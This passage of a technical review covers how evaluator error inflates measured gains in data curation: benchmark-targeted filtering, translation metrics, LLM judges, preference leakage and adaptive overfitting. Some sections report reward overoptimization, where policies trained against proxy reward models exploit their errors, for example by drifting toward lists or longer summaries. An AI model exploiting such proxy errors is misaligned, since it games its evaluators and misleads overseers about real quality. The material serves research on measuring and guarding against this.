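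Evaluator error could therefore explain the pattern in most of the study, but so could other causes. One appendix comes closer to isolating an error. The classifier trained on OpenOrca, whose documents are shorter than typical web documents, gave short documents higher scores. This bias disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths of the web documents in its training set to those of the reference set, so it came from an incidental length difference in the training data. The classifier trained on KnowledgePile did not have this bias.

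The researchers also proposed a definition of quality that needs no reference set: one dataset is better than another if a model trained on the first predicts the second more accurately than a model trained on the second does. When they damaged documents by shuffling the words, the cleaner datasets mostly ranked higher, as expected. But when they sorted text by OpenOrca classifier score, the highest-scoring text was not the best by this definition. Text with middling scores beat both the bottom 30% and the top 5%, so a model trained on middling text predicted the top 5% better than a model trained on the top 5% itself. The researchers suggest that middling text may be more varied.

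### Selecting for a test and scoring on other tests

Developers usually keep a filter because it improved a benchmark, so benchmarks already shape the selection indirectly. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi and colleagues (2025) used benchmarks to select data directly, with a method called benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR). They converted benchmark questions and a sample of 10 million web documents into numerical vectors, then ranked the documents by similarity to each question. A document's score was its best rank for any question. They used a small classifier to extend the scores to the whole corpus and kept the top 10% of tokens.

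The researchers trained more than 500 models to compare BETR with other filters at different scales. The strongest earlier filter in the comparison was DCLM-Baseline, a classifier whose developers had chosen its reference set by testing candidates on benchmarks. To reach the same accuracy on ten standard tests, models trained on data chosen by DCLM-Baseline needed 1.8 times as much computation as those trained on BETR's selections from one web corpus, and 2.5 times as much for another. The researchers summarize this as 2.1 times. Models trained on unfiltered text needed 4.7 times as much computation as BETR's for both corpora.

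To see whether the gain carried over, the researchers also aimed BETR at 39 other benchmarks and tested every model on both groups. These are the average scores of models with 7 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Selection | RefinedWeb corpus, 10 standard tests | RefinedWeb corpus, 39 other tests | Nemotron-CC corpus, 10 standard tests | Nemotron-CC corpus, 39 other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
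| No filter | 63.3 | 44.2 | 64.9 | 45.0 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 | 65.9 | 50.4 |
| BETR aimed at the 10 | 66.5 | 44.2 | 67.5 | 48.5 |
| BETR aimed at the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 | 66.6 | 50.6 |

Targeting the 39 tests also raised the average score on the ten by 1.7 points in each corpus, without using any of the ten tests' questions. This was enough to match or slightly beat DCLM-Baseline. The 0.2-point lead in the first corpus means little, because ten training runs on the same data at a smaller scale varied with a standard deviation of 0.24.

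Gains from targeting the ten tests carried over less well to other tests. In the first corpus, targeting raised scores on the ten by 3.2 points but did not change the average of the others. Within that average, language understanding rose from 44.2 to 47.7, while symbolic problem solving fell from 22.5 to 20.8. In the second corpus, the untargeted tests improved by 3.5 points, but DCLM-Baseline improved them by 5.4.

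Selecting data to match a single test can lower a model's scores on other tests. A model trained on data that BETR selected to match only Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, scored 26.2% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Its average on the ten tests was 52.1, against 56.0 for unfiltered text at the same scale. Performance on untargeted tests stayed flat as the number of targeted benchmarks rose from one to five, then improved as more were added. This suggests that the breadth of the target set matters more than any one good choice of test.

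BETR took its questions from the benchmarks' training sets. Using the actual test questions instead changed the average on the ten tests only from 62.3 to 62.4. The selection had matched the kind of question and gained almost nothing from particular items, so a new set of questions for the same ten tests would show about the same gain.

If the goal is general ability and the 39 other tests represent it, the study measures a systematic evaluator error using separate tests. In the first corpus, scores rose by 3.2 points on the ten tests but did not rise on the other 39. But those 39 tests are also benchmarks, and the researchers did not check whether BETR was right about individual documents. They also found that a language model predicted BETR's rankings with 82% accuracy, compared with 75% for the small classifier, yet the small classifier's selections produced a slightly better model. The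 researchers could not explain why. Accuracy at imitating a score may be a poor measure of how useful the resulting selection is.

The two studies disagree on whether a filter should be less strict when the training budget is larger. Mizrahi and colleagues found that the best share of the Nemotron-CC corpus to keep grew with the budget, from about 3% at $10^{20}$ operations to about 30% at $10^{23}$. The trend was weaker in the other corpus. Nait Saada and colleagues found no clear trend with their own filters once they allowed for noise, and think the difference may come from extrapolation in the earlier study. A team can't assume that a threshold that worked for a small model will work for a larger one.

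### Translation metrics and their own selections

In machine translation, the evaluator is often a neural metric, a network trained to predict how people would rate a translation. Some of these metrics require only the source sentence and its translation, so they can be used to filter training data. Peter, Finkelstein and colleagues (2023), in *There's no Data Like Better Data*, scored collections of 34 to 293 million sentence pairs with two such metrics, kept the higher-scoring half of each collection, and trained translation systems on it. On the main test set of 2023, every system trained on filtered data scored higher on a third metric than the system trained on all the data, by up to 2.8 points. A few specialized test sets showed no gain.

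The same study also measured evaluator error directly. The researchers made 200,000 faulty sentence pairs of each of several kinds, mixed each batch with the genuine pairs it came from, and set the filter to keep half. A perfect evaluator would keep none of the faulty pairs, and one that could not detect the fault would keep half of them. In some batches, one sentence in each pair was an untranslated copy of the other. The researchers' own metric kept 48% or 64% of these pairs, depending on which side they had copied, which is no better than chance in the first case and worse in the second. An older noise-detection tool kept none of them.

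Peter and colleagues attribute the failure to the multilingual model inside their metric, which handles many languages but does not distinguish between them. The metric was better than the older tool at catching subtler faults, such as a wrong city name in an otherwise correct sentence. The researchers created the faults themselves, so they knew which pairs were faulty without relying on a score. However, they did not train a translation system on the faulty data, and their real corpora had already been cleaned in a way that removes most such pairs.

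Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, tested what happens when the same metric both selects the training data and grades the result. From a pool of 10 million sentence pairs, they chose four sets of 80,000: one at random, and one each from the top scorers on CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX. Keeping the top 0.8% of the pool is strong selection, equal to 4.8 nats of KL divergence. The three filtered sets barely overlapped. They then trained a copy of Gemma-2B, a small general language model, on each of the four sets. On English to Chinese translation, the models scored as follows:

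| Training data chosen by | CometKiwi score | XCOMET score | MetricX score (lower is better) | BLEU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 | 21.70 |
| CometKiwi | **72.99** | 73.23 | 2.59 | **26.16** |
| XCOMET | 68.54 | **74.75** | 3.30 | 24.16 |
| MetricX | 72.08 | 73.81 | **2.44** | 23.07 |

Each of the three neural metrics scored the model trained on its own selection highest, so the choice of metric can determine which method appears best. On XCOMET, the model trained on XCOMET's selection scores highest of the four, 5.3 points above random choice. On CometKiwi, the same model scores only 0.8 points above random choice, while the model trained on CometKiwi's selection scores 5.2 points above it.

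The metrics were much more consistent on whether filtering helped at all. The nine metrics included versions that compare the output with a human translation, and simple measures such as BLEU, which counts the word sequences the two share. Across the three filtered models, filtering scored better than random choice in 25 of 27 comparisons. The gain is probably not entirely an artefact, because word-overlap measures work very differently from the neural metrics used to choose the data.

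Pombal and colleagues conclude that metrics favour systems trained on their own selections, and say that the other translation directions lead to similar conclusions. Their full results are more mixed. From English to German, German to English and Chinese to English, the model trained on CometKiwi's selection again scored best on CometKiwi, but on XCOMET and MetricX it also scored better than the model trained on each metric's own selection. From German to English, the models trained on the XCOMET and MetricX selections scored worse than one trained on randomly chosen data, even on the metric used for selection, so choosing training pairs with high scores does not guarantee a model whose translations score highly.

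Across all four directions, a metric ranked the model trained on its own selection first in 6 of 12 cases, and 4 of those 6 involve CometKiwi. A simpler explanation for those four is that CometKiwi chose the best data, since BLEU and chrF, another word-overlap measure, also ranked the model trained on CometKiwi's selection first in every direction.

The filtering experiment had no human ratings, so it does not isolate evaluator error. Even a perfectly accurate metric would give its own selection the highest score. For English–Chinese, three metrics produced three different winners, so at least two must be wrong. However, some of the gaps are small enough to be chance, especially MetricX's 2.44 against 2.59. The researchers found stronger distortion when a metric was used to choose directly among a model's finished translations, and they propose a way to correct the scores.

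### Preference pairs from the two extremes

Researchers often build preference pairs by generating several answers to each prompt, then labelling the one with the highest reward as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of generating more answers per prompt. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, on such pairs and evaluated it with AlpacaEval 2, in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of a reference model. Its length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers.

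| Answers generated per prompt | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45.2% |
| 20 | 46.9% |
| 60 | 43.0% |
| 400 | 42.0% |

With more answers to choose from, the chosen answer has a higher reward and the rejected one a lower reward, but the win rate fell with more than 20 answers. The model still did much better than before training, when its win rate was about 24%. The standard error of a simple win rate on 805 questions is about 1.8 points, so the early rise could easily be chance. The later fall of almost 5 points is more convincing, particularly because the unadjusted win rate also dropped, from 47.9% with 5 answers to 42.0% with 400. Two of the other three models in the study also did worse with many answers, and the third showed no steady improvement.

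The researchers' further experiments suggest that something other than reward overoptimization explains the series, though it looks like overoptimization. They assumed that rewards for a given prompt are roughly normally distributed and picked answers at fixed distances from the mean and at the extremes. Using 200 answers per prompt, they trained each of four models on each of the 21 pairings of seven such points. They then repeated the most informative pairings for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 answers per prompt, which gave these length-controlled win rates.

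| Chosen answer | Rejected: lowest reward | Rejected: two standard deviations below the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 42.0% | 49.1% |
| Two standard deviations above the mean | 39.4% | 50.7% |

The fall in win rate came mainly from the rejected answers. Using a less extreme rejected answer raised the win rate by 7 points in one row and 11 in the other. Using a less extreme chosen answer lowered it by 2.7 points in one column and raised it by 1.6 in the other, which is little more than noise. If overrated winners had caused the fall, this second change should have helped too.

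Avoiding the very bottom of the reward range mattered more than the exact position of the rejected answer. When the chosen answer was the one with the highest reward, a rejected answer at the mean or one standard deviation below it gave a win rate of about 48%, nearly as good as one two standard deviations below. The win rate fell to 28% when the rejected answer was two standard deviations above the mean, because the model could learn little from a pair whose rejected answer was that good.

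To fix this, the researchers still use the best of all the answers as the chosen one, but use the worst of only five random answers as the rejected one. If rewards are normally distributed, the worst of five is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, while the worst of 400 is about 3 below. Keeping the sample at five therefore stops the rejected answer from becoming more extreme as the researchers generate more answers. With this rule, win rates for all four models generally improved between 5 and 200 answers per prompt, except for a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. With a second reward model, win rates rose similarly and then plateaued.

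Why the lowest-reward answers do harm is less certain. The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the model's probabilities $\pi$ from their starting values $\pi_0$ to reduce

$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right),$$

where $y^+$ is the chosen answer, $y^-$ the rejected one, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant. Once the model separates the two answers by a wide margin, the loss is close to zero and the pair teaches it almost nothing more. Xiao and colleagues argue that extreme pairs reach this point too easily and lead the model to overfit to outliers. In support, they observed that pairs from the two extremes gave the lowest training loss without the best win rate.

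The study's mathematical argument has a gap, however. Its formula uses the reward model's scores, but DPO uses only the order of the two answers. The argument works only if answers with very different rewards are also easy for the model to tell apart. That is plausible, since the lowest-reward answer out of 400 may be garbled or off topic, but the study does not test it directly.

This experiment does not isolate the effect of evaluator error, and the best-supported explanation for its falling win rate does not require the reward model to be wrong. Even if the lowest-scoring of the 400 answers really is the worst, a pair that uses it as the rejected answer can be poor training data. A team that saw only the falling win rate might blame its reward model and spend money on a better one, when a different rule for picking the rejected answer would have helped more.

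All these win rates also came from an LLM judge. The researchers ran four tests with fixed answers on the repaired models, mainly to check for damage, and found none compared with the original chat model. But as the number of answers per prompt increased from 5 to 200, the judged win rate rose while scores on those tests hardly changed. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, went from 76.9% to 77.3%, and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, went from 40.6% to 39.7%. Such tests are poor measures of the quality of open-ended answers, so these results don't contradict the judge's. To learn whether users would notice the improvement, the researchers would have had to ask people to compare the answers.

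## Checking the result with a second evaluator or with people

A fresh set graded by the same evaluator removes sampling luck but not the systematic error. Adding more items only narrows the confidence interval around the evaluator's long-run score $E$, so the interval becomes less likely to contain the true quality $Q$. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, compared five systems on 4,961 prompts and found that confidence intervals computed from a judge's raw scores never contained the value from a more trusted source of labels. The team needs a grader that makes different mistakes, because even limiting the number of queries would not remove an error that is present in the first answer.

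### How independent the second evaluator must be

The normal model of selection extends easily to a second evaluator. Suppose a filter keeps the documents that the first evaluator scores highest, and the second evaluator's errors have the same spread and a correlation of $c$ with the first's. The second evaluator's mean score then rises by

$$\Delta s_2=\frac{\sigma_q^2+c\,\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_u^2}\,\Delta s_1.$$

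In the earlier equal-variance example, the top 10% gained 2.48 in score but only 1.24 in quality. A second evaluator with independent errors measures the gain correctly as 1.24. At $c=0.5$ it measures 1.86, which still includes half of the false gain.

Good judges share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers with trusted labels. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three judges together provide only as much information as 1.4 independent ones, by the standard formula $n/(1+(n-1)c)$, where $n$ is the number of judges and $c$ is the average correlation between their errors. Errors were about as correlated between leading models from different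 companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between leading models and small open-weight ones was only 0.07, but the small models were right just 66% of the time, so they would miss much of a real improvement.

A team can't assume that evaluators from different companies make independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. A team can find such overlap only by testing both evaluators on items with trusted labels.

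Adding more judges soon stops helping. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each labelled by 100 people. The nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent votes, and at that level of correlation even an unlimited number of judges could not exceed 2.6. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority human label 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong together. People disagree about many of these questions, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable minority readings.

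### Choosing translations with one metric and scoring them with another

In the data-filtering experiment by Pombal and colleagues, metrics influenced translations only through the training data. The same study let a metric choose among finished translations. A 7-billion-parameter model, Tower-v2, produced 20 candidates for each sentence. The metric scored each candidate using the others as reference translations, and the system kept the one with the best average score. In the baseline, the model wrote the most probable next word at each step. These are some of the results for English to Chinese.

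| Method of choosing translations | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | XCOMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 84.31 | 44.46 |
| Chosen by COMET | **88.38** | 72.55 | 81.95 | **85.58** | 40.21 |
| Chosen by BLEURT | 87.06 | **74.33** | 81.65 | 85.41 | 39.14 |

Choosing by COMET raised the scores of most other neural metrics but lowered BLEU, which measures word overlap, by 4 points. This doesn't show which metrics are wrong, since a good paraphrase can share few words with the reference. The researchers therefore looked at individual translations and found that when choosing by COMET left the word-overlap score unchanged, the COMET score still rose by almost 2 points on average. Choosing by BLEURT had a similar but smaller effect on COMET scores, so a related metric is partly distorted too.

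Human ratings give stronger evidence than a second automatic evaluator. In WMT24, a translation competition, a version of Tower-v2 that used COMET to choose its output came first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but human raters did not rank it first in all of them.

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MINTADJUST, which uses a translation's scores on other metrics to estimate the COMET score it would normally receive. The method needs no human ratings.

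1. Collect translations from a system that did not use COMET to choose its output.
2. Score each one with COMET and with four other metrics.
3. Train a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict the COMET score from the other four.
4. Score the affected system's translations with the four other metrics, and use the forest's prediction in place of the real COMET score.

The prediction is based on the other four metrics' scores, so it stays ordinary when only COMET overrates a translation. If all the metrics overrate it, the prediction is too high as well, so the method can't remove an error that every metric shares.

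The researchers tested the correction on the WMT24 results. They compared the affected system with each competitor and measured how closely a metric's confidence about which system was better agreed with the confidence from human ratings. A score of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Method | All competitors | Strongest competitors |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| XCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
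| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| Average of the other metrics, rescaled per translation | 0.8190 | 0.6757 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

Switching to another neural metric did not help, because XCOMET and MetricX agreed with human judgments slightly less than COMET did, even though the system had optimized COMET. MINTADJUST was no better than COMET across all competitors and only slightly better among the strongest. A variant that used only metrics that use a reference translation, and learned from all the other systems, reached 0.8656 across all competitors, but it was the best of 18 variants compared on the same test data, so its score is probably partly due to luck.

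### Judges and the models that wrote the training data

Developers often have a strong language model write training answers, then use the same model or a related one as the judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this inflates scores. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged these student models against each other.

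The study's leakage score compares two judges. If a judge gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50%. The first judge's rate is 10 points above the average, an excess of 20%. The score is the mean of the two judges' excesses, each calculated for the judge's own student. With GPT-4o and Gemini as judges and Mistral-7B as the student, the score depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the data.

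| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer fine-tuned on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Writer fine-tuned on the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The preference can therefore pass through an intermediate model. It was weaker, with a score of 5.2%, when the large models only chose between pairs of answers for DPO training, which is closer to curation by a judge. Part of the effect comes from style. In a later run with a newer Gemini judge, using another model to neutralize the style of the answers cut the score from 17.5% to 9.0%.

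The leakage score measures disagreement between judges, so it is zero when two judges overrate the same student equally. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 the score was −0.1%, which could mean that neither was biased or that both had the same bias. Human labels can distinguish these cases. On answers that people had already compared, GPT-4 wrongly favoured models trained on its own output 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly favoured their opponents. Adjusting its scores with a held-out set reduced this gap to 7.3 points, but asking it to avoid the bias did not help.

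### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

A team can try to make the selection score harder to exploit instead of checking the result afterwards. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the gold-model experiment of Gao and colleagues with five proxy reward models that differed only in their random seeds. It combined their scores in three ways, using the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With a quarter of the training labels flipped, best-of-$n$ on the average score still led to overoptimization, but the other two rules prevented it up to $n=12{,}500$. The final gold score was up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model.

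These rules work only when at least some members of the ensemble disagree about a bad answer. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five language models from scratch with different seeds and made five reward models from each. Reward models made from the same language model overrated each other's chosen answers, so an ensemble drawn from all five language models worked better than one drawn from a single language model. But even the members of the more varied ensemble shared errors. When the researchers trained a chat model against it, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for summary quality, and stopped including numbers when it was for factual accuracy.

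The researchers scored the results with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and with a general language model that had not seen those data. The language model's scores showed more overoptimization.

A newer method needs only one reward model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. Its predictions are poor for unusual answers, where the reward model is also likely to be unreliable, so the method uses the squared prediction error as a penalty:

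$$r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y)=\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\,\lVert P(x,y)-T(x,y)\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score, $T$ its features, $P$ the prediction and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on answers to school mathematics problems from GSM8K, then chose the best of 512 answers on three benchmarks.

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
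|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | **81.1%** | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | **11.9%** | **22.1%** |

On GSM8K, the reward model alone had reached 79.3% with fewer candidates, so the penalty's main benefit is that the team doesn't need to know when to stop adding candidates. On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model worked better than using it. The penalty detects unusual answers, not wrong ones, so it doesn't help when the reward model overrates a common kind of answer. Some of the gain may also come from formatting, since the answer the penalty rejected in the paper's example was wrong and also ignored the required format.

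### A judge tuned on 15 examples

Teams also rewrite a judge's instructions until its scores match human ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. After its instructions were tuned on 15 directories scored by senior engineers, it gave the exact reference score for 80% of them. With the same instructions, it did so for 51.9% of the full set of 54.

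These percentages correspond to 12 of 15 and 28 of 54. If the judge still matched the original 12, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Even without tuning, 12 matches out of 15 would be compatible with a true rate from about 55% to 93%. Some of the drop may instead come from errors in the reference scores, because only the 15 tuning directories had human scores, and a language model calibrated on those 15 scored the other 39. An agreement rate is useful evidence about a judge only if it is measured on human-labelled items that were not used for tuning.

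### A human audit of the selected data

The most direct check is to have people read a random sample of the selected documents and decide whether each one meets a written standard. A sample from the whole pool would contain too few selected documents to be of much use. If a filter keeps 1% of the pool, 400 random pages from the pool include about four that the filter would keep. The parsing fault in the earlier example would probably not appear in 400 pages from the pool, but it would affect about 200 of 400 pages from a selection that kept 0.2% of the pool.

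*Lost in the Funnel* (Somani, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in a Microsoft advertising system. A model estimated the probability that an advertisement was relevant to a search. Across all candidates, its estimates differed from the observed frequencies by less than 2 percentage points on average. Among the candidates that passed a set of filters, the same model's estimates differed by about 8 points.

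The study explains when this happens. Let $R$ be the true outcome minus the score, and let $A=1$ if an item passes the filter. Among items with the same score $S$,

$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid A=1,S]=\mathbb{E}[R\mid S]+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,A\mid S)}{P(A=1\mid S)}.$$

If the filter uses only the score, the covariance is zero and filtering doesn't change how accurate the score is at each level. In the normal model, for example, the top scores are too high before filtering and remain too high afterward. The covariance matters when later filters use other information about quality, which was the main cause in the advertising system. Curation pipelines often combine several filters, so the sample should come from the final selection.

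The pass rate measured from $n$ yes-or-no ratings has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the true pass rate. This is largest at $p=0.5$, where 400 ratings give a standard error of 2.5 percentage points and a 95% interval of about ±5 points. Halving the interval takes four times as many ratings. With 400 ratings each for the selection and a random sample from the pool, the interval for the difference is about ±7 points. If raters find no example of a particular fault in 400 documents, the team can be 95% confident that the fault affects less than about 0.75% of the selection.

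This kind of audit checks the documents, so the trained model's answers need a separate check. In the earlier invented example, measuring the real gain of 3 points to within ±3 points would take about 2,000 human ratings per model if the two models answered different prompts.

### Combining human labels with automatic scores

Prediction-powered inference can make a small number of human labels go further. In the form given by Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, the estimated pass rate is

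$$\hat\theta=\bar Y+\lambda\,(\bar J_{\text{all}}-\bar J_{\text{audit}}),$$

where $\bar Y$ is the human pass rate in the audit, and $\bar J_{\text{audit}}$ and $\bar J_{\text{all}}$ are the judge's pass rates on the audited documents and on a much larger sample. Suppose people pass 70% of the audited documents, while the judge passes 84% of them and 80% of the larger sample. The audit probably happened to draw slightly better documents than usual. With $\lambda=0.5$, the estimate falls to 68%. The judge's leniency cancels out because it affects both of its pass rates.

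The number of human labels saved depends on how well the judge predicts individual human labels. If their correlation is $\rho$ and automatic scores are plentiful, the best $\lambda$ reduces the variance to $1-\rho^2$ times its original value. At a correlation of 0.7, 400 human labels give the same precision as about 780 without the correction, and the interval shrinks from ±4.9 to ±3.5 points. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

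The method can also save nothing. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) tried it on workers' ratings of AI responses. The best judge explained only 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings, so by the formula above it could have narrowed the intervals by about 4% at most. In practice, the method's intervals were wider than those from human labels alone at every budget.

Each model also needs its own human labels. Fiedler tested the shortcut of measuring a judge's error rates on one model and using them to correct another model's scores. On a set of biology questions, this gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model. In the earlier invented example, where the judge was more lenient towards the curated model, correcting both scores with the baseline's error rates would raise the measured gain on unlimited prompts from 6 points to 8, although the true gain was 3.

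*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most of these methods also assume the team chose which items to label without looking at earlier results. A team that revises its policy after an audit should draw a new sample from the new selection. If it keeps using the old labels to compare policies, it can overfit to them too.

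## Why repeated, adaptive queries cost more than a fixed list

Even with a perfect evaluator, a team can report gains that aren't real. It measures every policy on the same finite set of items, and if it keeps revising the policy based on the scores, it gradually fits the policy to those items. How fast this happens depends on how many scores the team reads and whether it chose the policies before seeing any of them.

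### What counts as a query

A curation project draws on two finite samples: the preference data used to train the evaluator and the evaluation set used to compare policies.

Once a reward model is trained, its scores depend on the preference data only through its fixed weights, so a team can score a billion documents without using those data again. A larger pool allows stronger selection, which can pick up more of the evaluator's errors. The top 10,000 documents out of a billion are 11.5 nats from the pool, compared with 4.6 nats for the top 10,000 out of a million. The team reuses preference data only when it goes beyond scoring, for instance by testing 30 reward models on the same held-out comparisons and keeping the best.

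Each time a trained model's score guides the next policy, the evaluation set becomes a less reliable test. The same applies to less obvious uses, such as tuning training settings, choosing input features and deciding when to stop, which Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) mention in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. A team that scores 20 checkpoints of one training run and keeps the best has therefore made 20 queries. Scoring the same model twice with a deterministic grader does not add a query, but retraining with a new random seed and scoring the result does.

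Some systems get far more information about the development set from each query than a score alone provides. In *CurateEvo* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent rewrote the curation code over three rounds. After each round, the agent received the trained model's score on a development set, along with full records of the tasks the model had failed and any explanations from the grader. The researchers reported results on three other benchmarks that the agent never used, so fitting to the development set could not inflate the reported gain.

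A search can also adapt to a different sample. In *MetaCurate*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026) searched for a filter for records of coding agents at work. A language model judged which of two records would make the better training example, and they adopted a revised filter only if it agreed with the judge more often on a fixed set of such pairs. This search tested 45 filters without training any models, while a search that trained a model for each candidate tested three and cost 3.5 times as much. Because the search selected filters using the judged pairs, Kim and colleagues do not treat those pairs as an independent evaluation set. The finished filter then scored every record in the pool without using the pairs again.

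### A list fixed in advance

Suppose a team writes down $k$ policies before it sees any scores, trains a model on each, and scores every model on the same $n$ items. The items are independent draws from a larger population, and each item's score lies between 0 and 1. Let $S_j$ be the score that model $j$ would get on unlimited items and $\hat S_j$ its average on the $n$ items. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent bounded values strays from its mean, gives

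$$P\big(|\hat S_j-S_j|>\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

The chance that at least one of the $k$ scores is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most the sum of the separate chances, or $2k\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 50 policies, 5,000 items and $\delta=0.05$, all 50 scores are within 2.8 percentage points of their long-run values with 95% probability, so the team can pick the winner without a further correction. A gain over a baseline on the same list is the difference between two scores, so it could be off by twice as much.

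The limit rises slowly with the number of policies, $k$, because $k$ appears only inside a logarithm. It is 1.9 points for one policy and 3.5 points for 5,000.

### Where the proof fails

The second step, adding up the chances, works for any set of events. The first step fails when policies depend on earlier scores. Hoeffding's inequality requires a model chosen without reference to the items, so that its scores on them are independent draws with mean $S_j$. An adaptive team instead chooses policy $t$ by some rule $A$ from the answers so far:

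$$\pi_t=A(\hat S_1,\dots,\hat S_{t-1}).$$

The new policy depends on the items through the earlier scores, so the model's scores on those items are no longer independent draws around its long-run score. As Dwork and colleagues explain, the guarantee holds for any earlier answers fixed in advance and then tested on a fresh sample. But the team's earlier answers came from the same sample that grades the next model.

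One fix is to use new items for every query. With 5,000 items and 50 queries, each query gets 100 items, and the same formula then allows an error of up to 19.5 points.

Another is to count every policy that could have come up. On a yes/no test with $n$ items, a score can take only $n+1$ values, so after $k-1$ scores there are at most $(n+1)^{k-1}$ possibilities for the next policy. Bertran and colleagues use a general form of this argument. If a procedure can end only in one of a finite number of models, and that set of possible models was settled before anyone saw the evaluation data, the size of the set takes the place of $k$ in the formula. For exact scores this gives approximately

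$$\varepsilon\approx\sqrt{\frac{(k-1)\ln(n+1)+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The upper limit on the error is 21 points for 50 adaptive queries, compared with 2.8 for a fixed list, because $k$ is now outside the logarithm. This limit does not prove that a team's real error could ever be that large, or that it can grow in the same way.

### Five hundred guessers and a vote

A standard counterexample uses a test of 5,000 yes/no questions, half of which have the answer yes, and 500 guessers. Each guesser answers every possible question by a coin toss made in advance, so it is right half the time on fresh questions.

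On the $n = 5{,}000$ test items, a guesser's score has a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt n)$, or 0.71 points. The best of the 500 scores about 52%, which is 2 points above chance and well within the fixed-list limit of 3.1 points for 500 policies. The 501st query is the only adaptive one. It tests a majority vote of all 500 guessers, with the answers reversed for every guesser that scored below half. The vote scores about 60% on the reused items and 50% on fresh ones.

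The vote does so much better than its members because each of them has a slight advantage on the reused items. After the reversals, a guesser's average lead over 50% is the mean absolute value of its original deviation:

$$\mu=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\frac{1}{2\sqrt n}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi n}},$$

which is 0.56 points here. On any one item, each guesser is right with probability $\tfrac12+\mu$, independently of the others. The number of correct votes among $k$ guessers therefore has a mean of $k/2+k\mu$ and a standard deviation of about $\sqrt k/2$. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the majority is right with probability

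$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{k\mu}{\sqrt k/2}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right)\approx\frac12+\frac1\pi\sqrt{\frac kn}.$$

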